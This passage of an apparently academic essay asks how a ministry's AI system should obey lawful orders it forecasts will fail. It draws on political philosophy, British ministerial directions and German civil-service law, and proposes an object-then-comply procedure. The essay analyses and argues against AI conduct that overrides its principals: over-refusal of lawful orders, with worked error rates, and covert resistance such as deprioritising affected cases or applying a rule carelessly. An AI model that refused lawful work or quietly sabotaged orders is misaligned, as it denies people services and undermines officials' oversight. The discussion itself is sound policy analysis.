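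One can then define exclusion by which of the system's responses depend on the evidence. Suppose the ministry gives the system four versions of the case files, which support failure estimates of 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. A system that excludes the merits applies the income-matching rule in all four versions when the deputy minister has validly ordered it to. Its estimate still follows the evidence from 0.20 to 0.95 when someone asks for it neutrally. When the system is free to choose without an order, it applies the rule at 0.20 and declines at the other three values.

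Each part of the definition rules out another behaviour that looks like obedience. If the system's estimate falls towards one in three when the order arrives, the system is deferring or being sycophantic. If it applies the rule at 0.95 without an order, its forecasts don't guide its decisions, so the order has nothing to exclude. If it stops complying when the ministry multiplies the cost of failure by ten, while the order remains within the deputy minister's powers, it has been weighing obedience against harm all along. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the pattern is achievable, though none of their instructions told a model to act against its own estimate.

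This definition is weaker than Raz's in that it does not require the system to understand why it should leave the forecast out. A person who obeyed with so little understanding would seem more like a tool than a subject of authority. For many routine orders that may not matter. It matters more when an order might exceed the official's authority, because exclusion covers only what the official was entitled to decide. A model that had learned from thousands of valid orders to ignore its forecast could easily have learned to ignore it whenever anyone with a title gave an instruction, and its behaviour would not reveal this until someone gave an order that was not binding.

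## Recognising orders that do not bind

An order requires the system to set aside its own judgment only on matters the official was entitled to decide, so the system must first know the limits of her authority. It cannot learn those limits from the order itself. If an official's word settled whether she had the power to give an order, every order would be valid and her power would have no limits. The system must therefore judge for itself whether the order is valid, and act on that judgment. This is the first point at which belief and obedience cannot be separated, because the system's belief about the order's validity determines whether it obeys.

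Suppose the law lets the ministry "verify" claimants' income but lets only parliament set the conditions for the benefit. The deputy minister's rule stops a payment whenever two income records differ. That may be a way of verifying income, or it may amount to a new condition. A system that applies the rule has at least assumed that she has the power to make it.

The excluded forecast can also bear on whether an order is lawful. Courts in many countries will strike down a decision so unreasonable that no sensible official could have made it, and some also ask whether the harm is proportionate to the aim. The failure rate, which was the deputy minister's to judge, then becomes evidence about whether her decision was within her power. Under a lenient legal standard, the rule would probably survive even if 0.80 were nearer the truth, because a sensible official could hold an estimate of 0.30.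 But a system that expects a rule to fail may also find legal flaws that it would have overlooked in a rule it expected to work. A designer can reduce this risk by having the system first use the order and the statute to determine whether the official had the power to give the order, and consult the forecast only where the statute makes it relevant.

### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz compares mistaken orders to mistakes in adding up some thirty numbers. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the mistake is clear to anyone, though the total may be wrong by very little. A great mistake, such as a total that is out by several thousand, may be detectable only by doing the addition again.

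People under an authority can disregard its clear mistakes and still benefit from having it, because they can spot such mistakes without reconsidering the reasons the authority weighed. An exception for great mistakes would destroy that benefit, because people would have to redo the authority's work to find them.

An order to match incomes up to 31 June contains a clear mistake, since June has 30 days. The income-matching rule, with its expected value of −7, is a serious mistake by the system's figures, but this can't be seen from the order itself, so an exception for clear mistakes would not allow the system to refuse. Limits on legal power can also be clear or unclear. An order from an official in the transport ministry is clearly outside her powers, but a court could spend days deciding what "verify" means.

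Whether an order clearly exceeds the issuer's legal powers depends partly on who reads it. A language model that knows the statutes well might immediately see a problem that a clerk would need a week to find. However, a model produces wrong answers as quickly as right ones, so its speed is not evidence that the order clearly exceeds those powers. Agreement among lawyers who reviewed the order independently would be better evidence.

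### Gur's challenge

Gur (2018) argues that preemption gives the wrong answer in some cases that should be easy. Even competent and well-informed authorities sometimes order something wrong, and a good general rule can require something wrong in situations its makers did not foresee. Some of these wrongs are so grave and obvious that a moral agent must refuse to take part. Yet if the order excludes the reasons that make the act wrong, the subject may not act on them.

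Suppose one claimant's benefit pays for the electricity that runs her ventilator. Her file contains a notice that her power will be cut off tomorrow unless she pays the bill, and the rule stops her benefit today because of a mismatch in her records. The deputy minister was supposed to weigh hardship before giving the order, so hardship is among the excluded reasons. It would still be monstrous for the system to stop the benefit and do nothing else.

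A defender of Raz can answer that the deputy minister had no authority to order this. Gur considers that reply in the chapter *Lack of Authority*, where he goes through the conditions of the service conception and the usual limits of jurisdiction and procedure. He concludes that an authority could meet all of them and still give an order that people ought to disobey. For example, the deputy minister might have a statutory power, an excellent record and every required signature. One could add a condition that clearly wrong orders do not bind, but Raz was disinclined to adopt it, and Gur thinks it would turn Raz's theory into a substantively different one. Whether an order is wrong enough to meet that condition depends on the weight of the reasons for and against complying, including those the order is supposed to exclude.

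Alternatively, the defender can say that the order binds but excludes fewer reasons than it seems to, so the subject can still consider grave moral reasons. According to Barbara Levenbook's Jotwell review of his book, Gur answers that a subject can identify a gravely immoral application of an order only by reasoning from the entire balance of reasons, including those the order was supposed to exclude. A fixed list of forbidden acts would avoid this problem, since the system could apply it without weighing reasons, but Gur holds that nobody could list all such cases in advance.

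He is surely right about the list. His claim that the subject must always weigh all the reasons is less convincing, because a person can see that the ventilator must keep running without first estimating the savings from income matching. The claim is more convincing in less extreme cases. If the notice gives the claimant three weeks and the supplier has a hardship fund, the system cannot tell how bad the outcome is without thinking about it.

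Psarras (2025), in *Pre-emptive reasons, dispositions, and the authority of law*, calls the objection from justified disobedience a serious challenge to preemption. He also argues that courts can assess the authority of some directives without judging their content, and can settle by interpretation how much a directive excludes. A ministry's system can apply a version of this by checking who signed the order, which section of the statute it cites and whether the required consultation took place, without taking a view on income matching. An order can pass all these checks and still be terrible, so they reduce the problem Gur describes but do not remove it.

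### Quigley's case against deference

Mistakes range from clear to hidden, and most of the difficulty lies in between. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, calls the errors in the middle "suspicious". They are not obvious enough to justify refusing on sight, but troubling enough that a sensible person would stop and think. He argues that Raz has nothing useful to say about them, since Raz's account offers only deference and disobedience without deliberation.

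In one of Quigley's cases, a government bans travel between districts during a pandemic, and a woman lives a few streets from a sick relative across a district boundary. She is no expert on infection, and she accepts that the boundary had to go somewhere. But she knows that her relative is suffering and that she could help, which the people who drew the boundary did not know. Quigley calls this accidental expertise. Raz exempts people from authority in fields where they are experts, as a pharmacologist may be on drug safety, but nobody can define in advance the field in which a person will happen to know something important.

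People without expertise can also notice an authority's inconsistencies. In early 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised that masks were useful to medical staff and infected people but not to the general public. Zeynep Tufekci, an academic with no medical credentials, pointed out in a newspaper article that the advice made little sense and that a fear of shortages would explain it better. A ministry's system could be in the same position if the ministry told offices in one circular that the tax records were too unreliable for fraud investigations, and in another to stop payments based on those records.

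Raz holds that authority stops where the subject can know that it fails his conditions. Quigley finds two readings of "can know". If it covers only what is obvious beforehand, the rule doesn't settle cases where the subject merely suspects a failure. If it also covers whatever the subject could learn by investigating, the subject may have to consider everything about an important order before deciding whether it binds. Orders would then exclude the subject's own weighing of reasons only when they are unimportant or never raise a doubt.

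Quigley would let the subject deliberate and then disobey only if sufficiently confident. A person who is 51 per cent sure that the state is wrong should comply, but one who is more than, say, 75 per cent sure might not have to. Raz had rejected a related proposal, that the subject treat the authority's reasons as somewhat stronger than they appear. He argued that, without other information, the subject would still make more mistakes than the authority in the cases where they disagreed after this adjustment. Quigley replies that those cases usually differ from the rest because other information is available.

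The 75 per cent figure is only an illustration, and Quigley thinks the right threshold varies with the stakes and the person. Under his proposal, the ministry's system, using that figure, would refuse to apply the rule at 0.80 but comply at 0.63, the result after allowing for the deputy minister's opinion. Whether she could rely on the system would therefore depend on how reliable it had judged her to be.

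Quigley recommends a habit of obedience for most occasions. People drive to work by the same route without thinking, but they reconsider if they see a construction site. In the same way, a citizen should normally follow the law automatically, and should weigh all the reasons once something unusual interrupts the habit. Much of this suits a trained model, whose compliance is probably closer to a habit than to a decision to set reasons aside. But weighing all the reasons whenever something unusual happens is risky for a government system. Among 10,000 files, something unusual will turn up every day, and a claimant or a lobbyist could arrange for it to turn up. If the system reconsidered each time whether income matching was a good idea, the order would settle very little.

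Quigley also assumes that authority rests on the state's better knowledge. He says coordination is not enough to ground it, since a tyranny can coordinate people too, and that democratic legitimacy presupposes the state's authority and so cannot independently justify it. If he is right, the system has little reason to obey an official who forecasts worse than it does. But if the deputy minister's order binds because she answers to parliament, it still binds when the system forecasts better than she does. Quigley is still right that suspicious orders need some response. A citizen at a district boundary may have nobody to ask, but the system can hold back an unusual file and ask a lawyer or the deputy minister about it. To do this, it has to notice that something is odd, but it does not have to judge the policy.

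### Two tests for refusing

A system that cannot consult anyone in time still needs a rule for when to refuse. It could refuse every order it judges unlawful, or only those that are manifestly unlawful.

The narrower test comes from military law, which has long dealt with soldiers who commit crimes under orders. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a soldier may plead superior orders only if he was legally bound to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. An Israeli military court gave the best-known description of the idea in 1958, after border police shot villagers at Kafr Qasim who were returning home during a curfew they did not know about. The court wrote that the illegality of such an order should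 fly above it like a black flag. German civil service law similarly excuses officials from obeying orders they can recognise as criminal.

These rules mainly determine who is to blame afterwards. A soldier who suspects that an order is unlawful may still refuse it, at his own risk. Using manifest illegality to decide when an AI system refuses therefore takes the idea further than military law does. The reason for doing so is that the broader test would lead to too many mistakes.

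Suppose the ministry gives the system 1,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful. A system that refuses every order it judges unlawful correctly refuses 9 of the 10. It also wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the 990 lawful orders, or about 50, so about 85 per cent of its refusals are mistaken. A system that refuses only orders it judges manifestly unlawful correctly refuses 5 of the 10 and wrongly refuses 0.2 per cent of the lawful orders, or about 2.

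| | Refuses whatever it judges unlawful | Refuses only what is manifestly unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful orders refused (of 10) | 9 | 5 |
| Unlawful orders carried out | 1 | 5 |
| Lawful orders refused (of 990) | about 50 | about 2 |
| Share of refusals that are mistaken | about 85% | about 28% |

When a system carries out an unlawful order, the people subject to it are harmed. If the income-matching rule is unlawful, up to 10,000 claimants may lose payments that only parliament could take away, and many will not know that they have grounds to appeal. The orders that the narrow test misses are also likely to be technical ones, in which an official stretches the meaning of a word like "verify", because nothing about them looks like a crime. Mistaken refusals harm a wider range of people. Claimants wait for payments that a lawful order would have released, other offices cannot plan, and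 voters find that a government they elected cannot carry out its policy. These refusals would probably be most common for new policies, since a system has more trouble judging unfamiliar orders, so a newly elected government would face more of them than one that changed nothing.

Moving from the narrow test to the broad one stops 4 more unlawful orders but causes about 48 more mistaken refusals. The change is worthwhile only if carrying out an unlawful order is, on average, at least 12 times as bad as refusing a lawful one. That ratio is easy to believe for an order to delete claimants' appeals, but the narrow test would catch such an order anyway. It is doubtful for an order that misreads the ministry's power to verify income.

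The answer depends heavily on how often officials break the law. If 100 of the 1,000 orders were unlawful and the error rates stayed the same, the broad test would stop 40 more unlawful orders but also cause about 43 more mistaken refusals. A ministry that has begun to ignore the law therefore needs the broad test, but is also the least likely to install it.

Combining the two tests works better than using either alone when there is time to ask a lawyer. The system could refuse the 7 orders that look manifestly unlawful and send the other 52 or so that it doubts to a lawyer, who would find 4 unlawful orders among them. A lawyer could manage that many questions, but one who reports to the deputy minister may not be free to answer honestly.

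### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025), the best-known proposal for building legal limits into AI systems, favours refusing more often. It argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. It says designers should build these agents to refuse illegal actions and to comply rigorously with a broad set of legal requirements, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Earlier schemes tried to translate statutes into computer code, but the paper argues that this is no longer necessary because current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. It also proposes that the law should place duties directly on AI agents.

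Their main worry is "AI henchmen", their term for agents that break the law whenever their principals tell them to. An official with an unlawful plan has always needed other people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse or report it. If each of ten clerks independently had an even chance of recognising an unlawful order, the chance that at least one would do so would be 99.9 per cent. Ten copies of one AI system will tend either all to recognise the order as unlawful or all to miss it, so the chance stays close to 50 per cent. A ministry that replaces its clerks with a system that obeys every order therefore loses this protection. Installing the narrow test restores only part of it.

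The proposal does not set a level of confidence at which an agent must refuse, and it leaves much about unsettled law to further research. Its emphasis on core constitutional and criminal law helps, because those laws cover many of the worst abuses. But constitutional law also contains some of the least settled questions a government faces. Courts could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether a guarantee of fair procedure requires a hearing before the ministry stops a payment. An agent that refused whenever it saw a serious legal argument against an order would block much of ordinary government, while one that waited for certainty would hardly ever refuse.

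The proposal faces objections from opposite directions. A sceptic about AI judgement will say that whoever trains the agent's reading of the law gains some of a court's power without public hearings or appeals. Applied to 10,000 cases, one mistaken reading could block a policy before any judge had heard of it. A sceptic about the law will say that an agent that follows the law is no help when the law itself is the problem, as when a government dismantles democratic controls through valid statutes. The proposal's defenders can accept the second objection and still reply that a partial safeguard is better than none. To meet the first, they would need to let courts quickly correct the agent's legal judgements, and have the agent pause rather than issue a final refusal wherever the law is uncertain. Legislation may also contain gaps that no reading can fill. Ehrenberg (2013) argues in *Law's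 Authority is not a Claim to Preemption* that people have to fall back on their own reasons where the law has gaps. An AI system that reaches such a gap should say so before filling it.

### Reopening a settled order

Once the system has determined that an order is binding, it should stop reassessing whether to obey it. Some later events justify reopening the decision, but in most of those cases it goes back to the deputy minister.

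**New facts** are facts that she could not have considered when she gave the order. Suppose she told the ministry that the rule would wrongly stop no more than 2 per cent of payments, but caseworkers have confirmed 60 wrongful stops in the first 500 cases. That is 12 per cent, or about 1,200 of all 10,000 cases if that rate held. The system should take this to her before it continues. If she has seen the figures and confirms the order, the question is settled again. The system may also pass on a better argument drawn from the old files, but it has no reason to pause for one. Otherwise it could reopen any order just by thinking about it for longer.

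A **change in scope** means the order no longer covers what the system is doing. The deputy minister approved the rule for one benefit, but a manager now feeds pension records into the same program. Even if the rule has worked perfectly, nobody with the authority to approve it for pensions has done so, so the system needs a new order.

A **court ruling** can end the order's force. If a court suspends the rule, the system should stop applying it, whatever its own forecast and whatever the deputy minister says. It may still be unclear whether the order binds if the ruling concerns a similar rule in another ministry, or if the government claims that an appeal has lifted the suspension. If the government claims this, the system should follow the suspension until it has seen the appeal court's decision, because the official whose order is in dispute should not settle the dispute.

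The last ground is **grave and irreversible harm**, where the system may have to act on its own judgement of the merits. The law has a similar exception. Ehrenberg points out that many legal systems allow a defence of necessity, which lets people break a rule to prevent a greater evil, sometimes for reasons the legislature had considered and rejected. A court decides afterwards whether they were right. An AI system cannot stand trial, so its exception should be narrower. It may decline to carry out the particular act and alert a person at once, but it may not replace the official's policy with its own.

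The system would keep paying the claimant with the ventilator, tell a caseworker why, and go on applying the rule to everyone else. Another week of wrongful payment costs the ministry little, and it can recover the money. Most wrongful stops would not qualify for this exception because the ministry can repay what it owes, although repayment will not restore a home lost in the meantime.

Large numbers make this exception harder to apply. If each of the 10,000 cases carried a one in a thousand chance of grave harm, the system should expect 10 people to suffer it, without knowing which. The deputy minister had to weigh that risk, and if it alone entitled the system to refuse, hardly any large programme could go ahead. The claimant's file, however, contains a fact about one person that the deputy minister did not have. Protecting this claimant but not the other ten is uncomfortable, because they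 would suffer just as much. The system can at least give the deputy minister the figure of 10 before the first payment stops, so that she can consider it in her decision.

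## Recording the objection and carrying out the order

Suppose the deputy minister's order is lawful, no claimant's file calls for an exception, and the system still expects the income-matching rule to fail. It should apply the rule without changing its view. The ministry then has to decide who hears that view, when, and what happens next. Civil servants and judges faced this problem long before AI systems did, and some governments have written procedures for it.

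### The British ministerial direction

In Britain, the Treasury appoints the most senior official in each department as its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. The Treasury's rulebook, *Managing Public Money*, sets four tests for any significant proposal. Regularity means the spending has a legal basis and the authority of Parliament and the Treasury. Propriety means it meets high standards of public conduct. Feasibility means the department can carry out the proposal accurately and on time with the resources it has. To judge value for money, the official compares the proposal with the alternatives and with doing nothing, allowing for the chances of different degrees of success or failure. The system's comparison of −7 with 0 has the same form.

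An accounting officer must examine a minister's aims before accepting them. If a proposal fails a test, the official first looks for a way to change it so that it passes. If there is none and the minister still wants to go ahead, the official asks for a written direction and specifies which test the proposal fails. Once the minister gives the direction, the official must follow it "without further ado". The official must promptly send the papers to the Treasury, the head of the National Audit Office and two committees of MPs, one of which examines spending across government. The request and the direction then go on the government's website, unless the public interest requires confidentiality. Even then, the auditors and committees receive the papers, with an estimate of when the need for secrecy will end.

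Those are the rules as of June 2025. HM Treasury's *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026) announced a revised edition in April 2026, with new guidance on "novel, contentious or repercussive" spending.

After a direction, the official implements the decision but the minister bears responsibility for it, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. The official doesn't have to start believing that the proposal is good value. If asked, the official must explain the minister's course of action, which the official can do without endorsing it. The official should still try to bring the policy up to standard as soon as possible. If circumstances change significantly, the official should ask the minister whether she still supports the direction. A direction does not permit unlawful action.

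### The Rwanda letters

In April 2022, the Home Office was about to sign an agreement to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, whose government would process their claims. On 13 April, its permanent secretary, Matthew Rycroft, told the Home Secretary in *Letter from Matthew Rycroft to Rt Hon Priti Patel (accessible)* (2022) that the plan passed three of the four tests, but that he could not say the same for value for money. The asylum system was costing over £1.5 billion a year, so the savings might be large, but only if the policy deterred people from crossing the Channel, and the evidence of a deterrent effect was highly uncertain.

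Rycroft wrote that the policy might have the necessary deterrent effect, but that he did not have enough evidence to conclude that it would. This was not a prediction that the policy would fail, and an AI system should make the same distinction. An estimate of 0.50 looks the same in a file whether it comes from thousands of similar cases or from almost no evidence, but an official might reasonably order a trial in the second case and not the first.

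He therefore asked for a written instruction, adding that it was "entirely appropriate" for the Home Secretary to make the judgement. He said he would "of course" follow the instruction, and the department would support the policy to the best of its abilities.

Patel (2022) replied the same day in *Response from Rt Hon Priti Patel to Matthew Rycroft (accessible)*. She accepted that the government could not accurately model the deterrent effect from the start, but argued that costs and deaths would rise if it did nothing and that there was a credible case for long-term savings. She said that Denmark, Greece and Australia had succeeded with deterrents, but gave no figures. She thought it would be imprudent to let the absence of modelling delay the policy, so she formally directed him to proceed "with immediate effect". Her disagreement with Rycroft was less about the evidence than about whether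 to proceed without accurate modelling, which he had already said was for her to decide.

The letters became public on the afternoon of Easter Saturday. Green (2022) points out in *What the Home Secretary's Ministerial Direction on Rwanda signifies* that the government had announced the scheme and published its agreement with Rwanda two days earlier. Publication therefore came too late for people to influence the minister's decision, though it allowed them to hold her to account for it.

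One direction can cover a lot of spending. Civil Service World's *Rwanda asylum scheme will boost Home Office staff wellbeing, Patel says* put the cost of the partnership at £120 million when the letters appeared. In December 2023, Rycroft (2023) told two parliamentary committees that the same direction covered a £100 million payment that April and a £50 million payment planned for 2024–25. The Supreme Court had ruled the policy unlawful the month before, and a new government abandoned it in July 2024. The following month, in *Sir Matthew Rycroft to Nick Timothy MP 16 August 2024*, Rycroft (2024) explained a total of £700 million, which included charter flights and the cost of responding to legal challenges.

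Events did not settle whether he was right, because the scheme barely operated and nobody found out whether it would have deterred anyone. The court objected to the policy's legality, which he had assessed favourably. The 2022 letters do show what he and the minister each knew at the time, and that the minister made the decision.

### The German duty to object

German federal officials have a duty to object to orders, but only on legal grounds. Section 62 of the Federal Civil Service Act requires them to advise and support their superiors and carry out their orders. Section 63 makes them personally responsible for the lawfulness of what they do. These duties conflict when an order is unlawful, so section 63 also provides a way to resolve the conflict.

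An official who doubts that an order is lawful must tell the immediate superior without delay. If that superior upholds the order and the doubts remain, the official must go to the next superior up. If the second superior confirms the order, the official must carry it out and is not personally responsible for it. The official can demand the confirmation in writing. The exceptions are orders that violate human dignity and orders that would involve a criminal or regulatory offence the official can recognise as such.

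The section also lets the immediate superior require the official to act at once if delay would be dangerous and the higher superior cannot decide in time. The official is again free of responsibility, with the same exceptions, and can ask for written confirmation straight afterwards.

Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2021), the German parliament's research service, examined this duty in *Informations- und Fragerecht eines Abgeordneten bezüglich Remonstrationen von Beamten*. Responsibility moves to the superior only after both stages, so an official who objects to an immediate boss and then gives up remains responsible. The procedure protects the official and helps the authority catch its own legal errors. The objection goes into the file on the disputed matter, not the official's personnel file, and usually only the superiors know of it.

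A member of parliament had asked when the government could refuse to disclose objections by the heads of federal agencies. The researchers thought that parliament had a strong interest in the answer, because such objections show where officials doubted the legality of the government's instructions. But publicity could expose an official to hostility, damage their career and discourage colleagues from objecting. The researchers suggested several compromises, including anonymised answers and confidential committee sessions. Publishing only the number of objections would not affect anyone's privacy.

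In Germany, the doubt about whether "verify" allows the deputy minister to stop payments would fall under section 63. The forecast of 0.80 would fall under the general duty to advise instead, since a lawful rule can still be a bad one. An AI system should also keep the two separate, because a lawyer has to answer the legal doubt and the deputy minister has to respond to the forecast.

Other parts of the German procedure apply less directly to an AI system. It has no legal responsibility that a superior could remove. Confirmation would still identify who is responsible for the decision, but the staff who maintain the system should remain answerable for the quality of its forecasts. The case for secrecy is also weaker because the system has no career to lose, although the analysts who work on it could still lose theirs.

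### A judge who followed a precedent he criticised

Lower-court judges often have to apply a ruling they think is wrong, and they can explain their disagreement in the same opinion in which they apply it. Richard Posner did this in *Khan v. State Oil*, a 1996 decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit.

Barkat Khan leased a petrol station from State Oil. The company suggested a retail price and sold him petrol at 3.25 cents a gallon below it. He could charge more, but he had to hand the excess to State Oil, so he gained nothing by doing so. In *Albrecht v. Herald Co.* (1968), the Supreme Court had held that a supplier who sets a maximum resale price automatically breaks antitrust law. Judge Richard Posner thought this was bad economics, since a price ceiling usually helps consumers. He wrote of the precedent's "increasingly wobbly, moth-eaten foundations", said it should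 be overruled, and predicted that one day it would be. He applied it anyway and ruled against State Oil, because only the Supreme Court could overrule its own decisions.

The Supreme Court took the case and in 1997 unanimously overruled *Albrecht*, agreeing with Posner on the merits. Courts would now judge maximum resale prices by their actual effects on competition. The justices also agreed with him that the court of appeals had been right to follow the precedent despite disagreeing with it.

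The case ended unusually well, since many criticised precedents last longer than the 29 years *Albrecht* stood. Even so, State Oil had to fight for another year to escape a ruling whose author thought the underlying law was unsound. Posner's criticism could do some good because the losing party had a right to ask a higher court for review, and that court could change the rule. An objection in a ministry has no such route if it reaches only the person who gave the order, however well argued it is.

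### What AI developers ask of their models

AI developers have begun to write down how their models should handle disagreement. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to give honest opinions even when they are unwelcome. Claude should say when a course of action seems mistaken but respect the final decision of the people it works for, and it should follow their policies within reasonable limits even when it disagrees. It can raise concerns in the conversation, propose an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part, as a "conscientious objector" would. It should not resist through deception, sabotage or deliberately poor work. If it declines, it should say so openly, though it need not always give its reasons.

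OpenAI takes a similar approach in the 2025 editions of its Model Spec. Its models should not be sycophantic. They can push back politely against a request that seems to conflict with the user's longer-term aims, but should respect the user's decision. A model that is unwilling to do a whole task should say so and not pass off weaker work as its best.

A ministry could not adopt either document as its procedure without changes. An accounting officer who receives a lawful direction must carry it out, whereas both companies give their models more room to decline on their own judgement. Neither document describes anything like a direction, with written confirmation and copies to an auditor. Anthropic also limits its constitution to its general-access models and notes that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so a government that buys a specialised model should ask what guided its training.

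Rank is another difficulty, because both companies tell their models to generally give more weight to whoever sets up the product than to a person typing into it. If a contractor configures the ministry's system and the deputy minister types her order into a chat window, the contractor's instructions carry more weight than hers. The ministry has to correct this by stating in the system's standing instructions who may give which orders.

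Those instructions should also say that the system may report to the auditor. Anthropic asks Claude, at least for now, not to report misconduct to outsiders on its own initiative, but allows it to use a channel the people in charge have provided. Without such a channel, the system could raise its concerns only with the people it was working for.

### A procedure for the income-matching rule

A ministry can build its own procedure from these practices.

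The system should **object before acting**, while changing course is still cheap. Like an accounting officer, it should first look for a version of the policy that avoids the problem. Suppose it proposes to apply the rule to 500 of the 10,000 cases and to continue only if the rule works. If gains and losses are proportional to the number of cases and the trial gives a clear answer, the expected value on the system's figures is

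0.05 × (−7) + 0.95 × 0.20 × 5 = +0.60.

On the deputy minister's figures it is

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.70 × 5 = +3.35,

compared with +0.5 for applying the rule to every case at once. Both of them should prefer the trial, even though they still disagree about the forecast. A real trial would take time and might give an unclear result, so she could have good reason to reject it, for example if a court had set a deadline.

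The system should state its credence and its reasons once. It should report 0.80 as its estimate from the files and 0.63 as its estimate after allowing for her opinion. If it reported only 0.63, an auditor could not tell how much of the change came from evidence and how much from deference. It should write to her again only if it has new facts.

The record should name the person who made the decision. The deputy minister confirms the order in writing and gives her own estimate and her reasons. If she doesn't answer an objection within a fixed period, say two working days, it should go to the minister. Treating her silence as confirmation would let her avoid putting her name to the decision, and treating it as cancellation would let the system block a policy by objecting while she was on leave. In an emergency, the system can follow the German practice of acting at once on the deputy minister's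 instruction and obtaining written confirmation afterwards. The record should also date the order accurately. Rycroft's letter of 2023 dates the Rwanda direction to 16 April, the day it was published, although Patel's letter is dated 13 April. An automated system could process every case in those three days.

Once the deputy minister has confirmed the order, the system should comply fully. It would be disobeying if it put the affected cases at the back of the queue or applied the rule carelessly to make its forecast come true. Patel told Rycroft to manage the risks he had identified as best he could. The system can help manage the risks it has identified by listing the claimants whose records are most likely to be wrong, so that caseworkers can check them first if the deputy minister agrees.

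Finally, the ministry should **keep the record open to auditors**. They should receive it at the same time as the deputy minister, in a form that neither she nor the system can later alter.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Order | Apply the income-matching rule to 10,000 cases |
| Chance of failure | 0.80 from the files; 0.63 after allowing for the deputy minister's view |
| Expected value | −7.0 from the files; −4.5 after the allowance |
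| Main ground | One large employer's records arrive a month late |
| What would change the forecast | A trial with very few wrongful stops |
| Alternative offered | Apply the rule to 500 cases first |
| Decision | Order confirmed by the deputy minister, with the time, her estimate of 0.30 and her reasons |
| Next review | After the first 500 cases |

After a year, the ministry can give both estimates a Brier score, where lower is better. If the rule has failed, the system's estimate of 0.80 scores 0.04 and the deputy minister's scores 0.49. If the rule has worked, the system's scores 0.64 and hers scores 0.09. One result proves little, but fifty would give the ministry real evidence of how far to trust the system's objections and its own officials' judgement.

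### Too many objections

British ministers issued seven directions in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*. Each one is noticeable because there are so few. An accounting officer presumably thinks hard before forcing a minister to overrule official advice in writing, because they have to keep working together. An AI system has no such reason to hold back, and it could object thousands of times a day.

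Much of this problem disappears if the system objects once to the rule instead of in each of the 10,000 cases. But suppose a large ministry gives 1,000 orders a year, the system thinks 200 of them are mistaken, and 10 of those would do serious damage. The responsible official has time to read 20 objections properly. If they arrive in no particular order, she can expect to read only one of the serious ones. If the system ranks them by expected loss and eight of the serious ones are in the top 20, she will read eight.

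The ranking depends on the system's own forecasts, which may be unreliable. If the system has badly underestimated the harm from an order, its objection will rank near the bottom. The ministry should therefore log the other 180 objections, and the auditor should read a random sample of them.

A minimum expected loss filters objections better than a fixed quota. Most of the British directions in 2020 concerned support for businesses during the pandemic, when the government was spending quickly on uncertain schemes. If accounting officers had been allowed only seven requests a year, they would have used them up just when ministers most needed warnings. With a minimum loss, the number of objections can rise in a bad year, though the ministry may then need more people to read them.

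### Dissent as political pressure

The deputy minister might say that a published objection is not neutral. Once the system's forecast is public, her opponents can say that the ministry's own computer gives the policy an 80 per cent chance of failing, and few will mention that her estimate was 0.30. A system that could choose when to publish its warning, or how to word it for the press, would have influence over policy without responsibility for it.

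Some pressure on officials is legitimate, since accountability requires them to explain their decisions, but the system should not control that pressure. Fixed rules should determine which objections become public and when. The deputy minister's reasons should appear beside the forecast, along with the system's past accuracy, so that readers can discount an 80 per cent forecast from a system with a poor record.

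Since 2011, Britain has had a presumption that directions are published, according to the official list of *Ministerial Directions*. Some may remain confidential. When an MP asked whether there had been any confidential directions since July 2024, Murray (2026), in *Ministerial Powers*, answered for the Treasury that it does not publish such information. In Germany, by contrast, objections normally stay inside the authority, partly so that officials will feel free to make them. An AI system will not be afraid of publicity, but a minister embarrassed by a published forecast could stop asking for forecasts, or buy a system that objects less.

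That risk is a good reason to separate audit from publication. Auditors should see every objection immediately. The public could see the number of objections immediately and the objections themselves after a fixed delay, or sooner if the harm would be hard to reverse. A delay makes it harder for claimants to challenge a decision, so anyone who loses a payment under the rule should be able to obtain the forecast for an appeal.

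### Records that nobody reads

An accurate forecast doesn't help the claimants if nobody reads it. Worse, the procedure could become a ritual in which the system objects, the deputy minister confirms without reading, and everyone cites the record as proof of care. The Rwanda scheme went ahead despite a clear objection, and spending continued under the same direction for years.

However, the published directions are a biased sample because they include only cases where the official's warning failed to change the minister's mind. Durrant writes in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* that ministers who hear a policy may be poor value or impractical normally choose another option. If so, the requirement has much of its effect before any direction is issued, because ministers know they would have to sign one to go ahead. Nobody can easily measure how many bad policies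 this prevents.

A record can also matter years later. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the senior official in Britain's overseas aid department, thought that paying for the Pergau dam in Malaysia would be poor value for money, and he asked for a direction. Most earlier directions remain secret, but Civil Service World reports that his had unexpected consequences, which led to the routine publication of directions. The National Audit Office examined the project, and in 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful, after the government had already committed the money.

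A ruling on the income-matching rule three years later would be too late for many claimants, so a named person should have to read the record by a deadline. For example, the auditor could have five working days to ask the deputy minister for an explanation, and at the review after 500 cases the deputy minister could be required to look at the number of wrongful stops before confirming the order again. The system would keep applying the rule while the auditor read the file, unless someone with the power to suspend the order did so.

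## When the order is to state or assume something

The system can apply the income-matching rule while expecting it to fail, because stopping a payment and making a forecast are different pieces of work. Some orders remove that difference. If the deputy minister tells the system to estimate the chance of failure and to make the answer 0.30, the work she is ordering is itself a judgement, and the system can do it only by reporting a view it does not hold. This is the second point at which belief and obedience cannot be separated. (The first was deciding whether an order is valid.)

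Most orders about what to write are milder than this. In the ministry, the system's estimate is 0.80 from the files alone and 0.63 after allowing for the deputy minister's opinion. Her own estimate is 0.30. How far the system can go along with her number depends on what she wants done with it.

| Order | What the system can honestly write | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the appeals office on a 0.30 chance of failure | "Assuming a 0.30 chance of failure, expect about 500 wrongful stops" | Acceptance |
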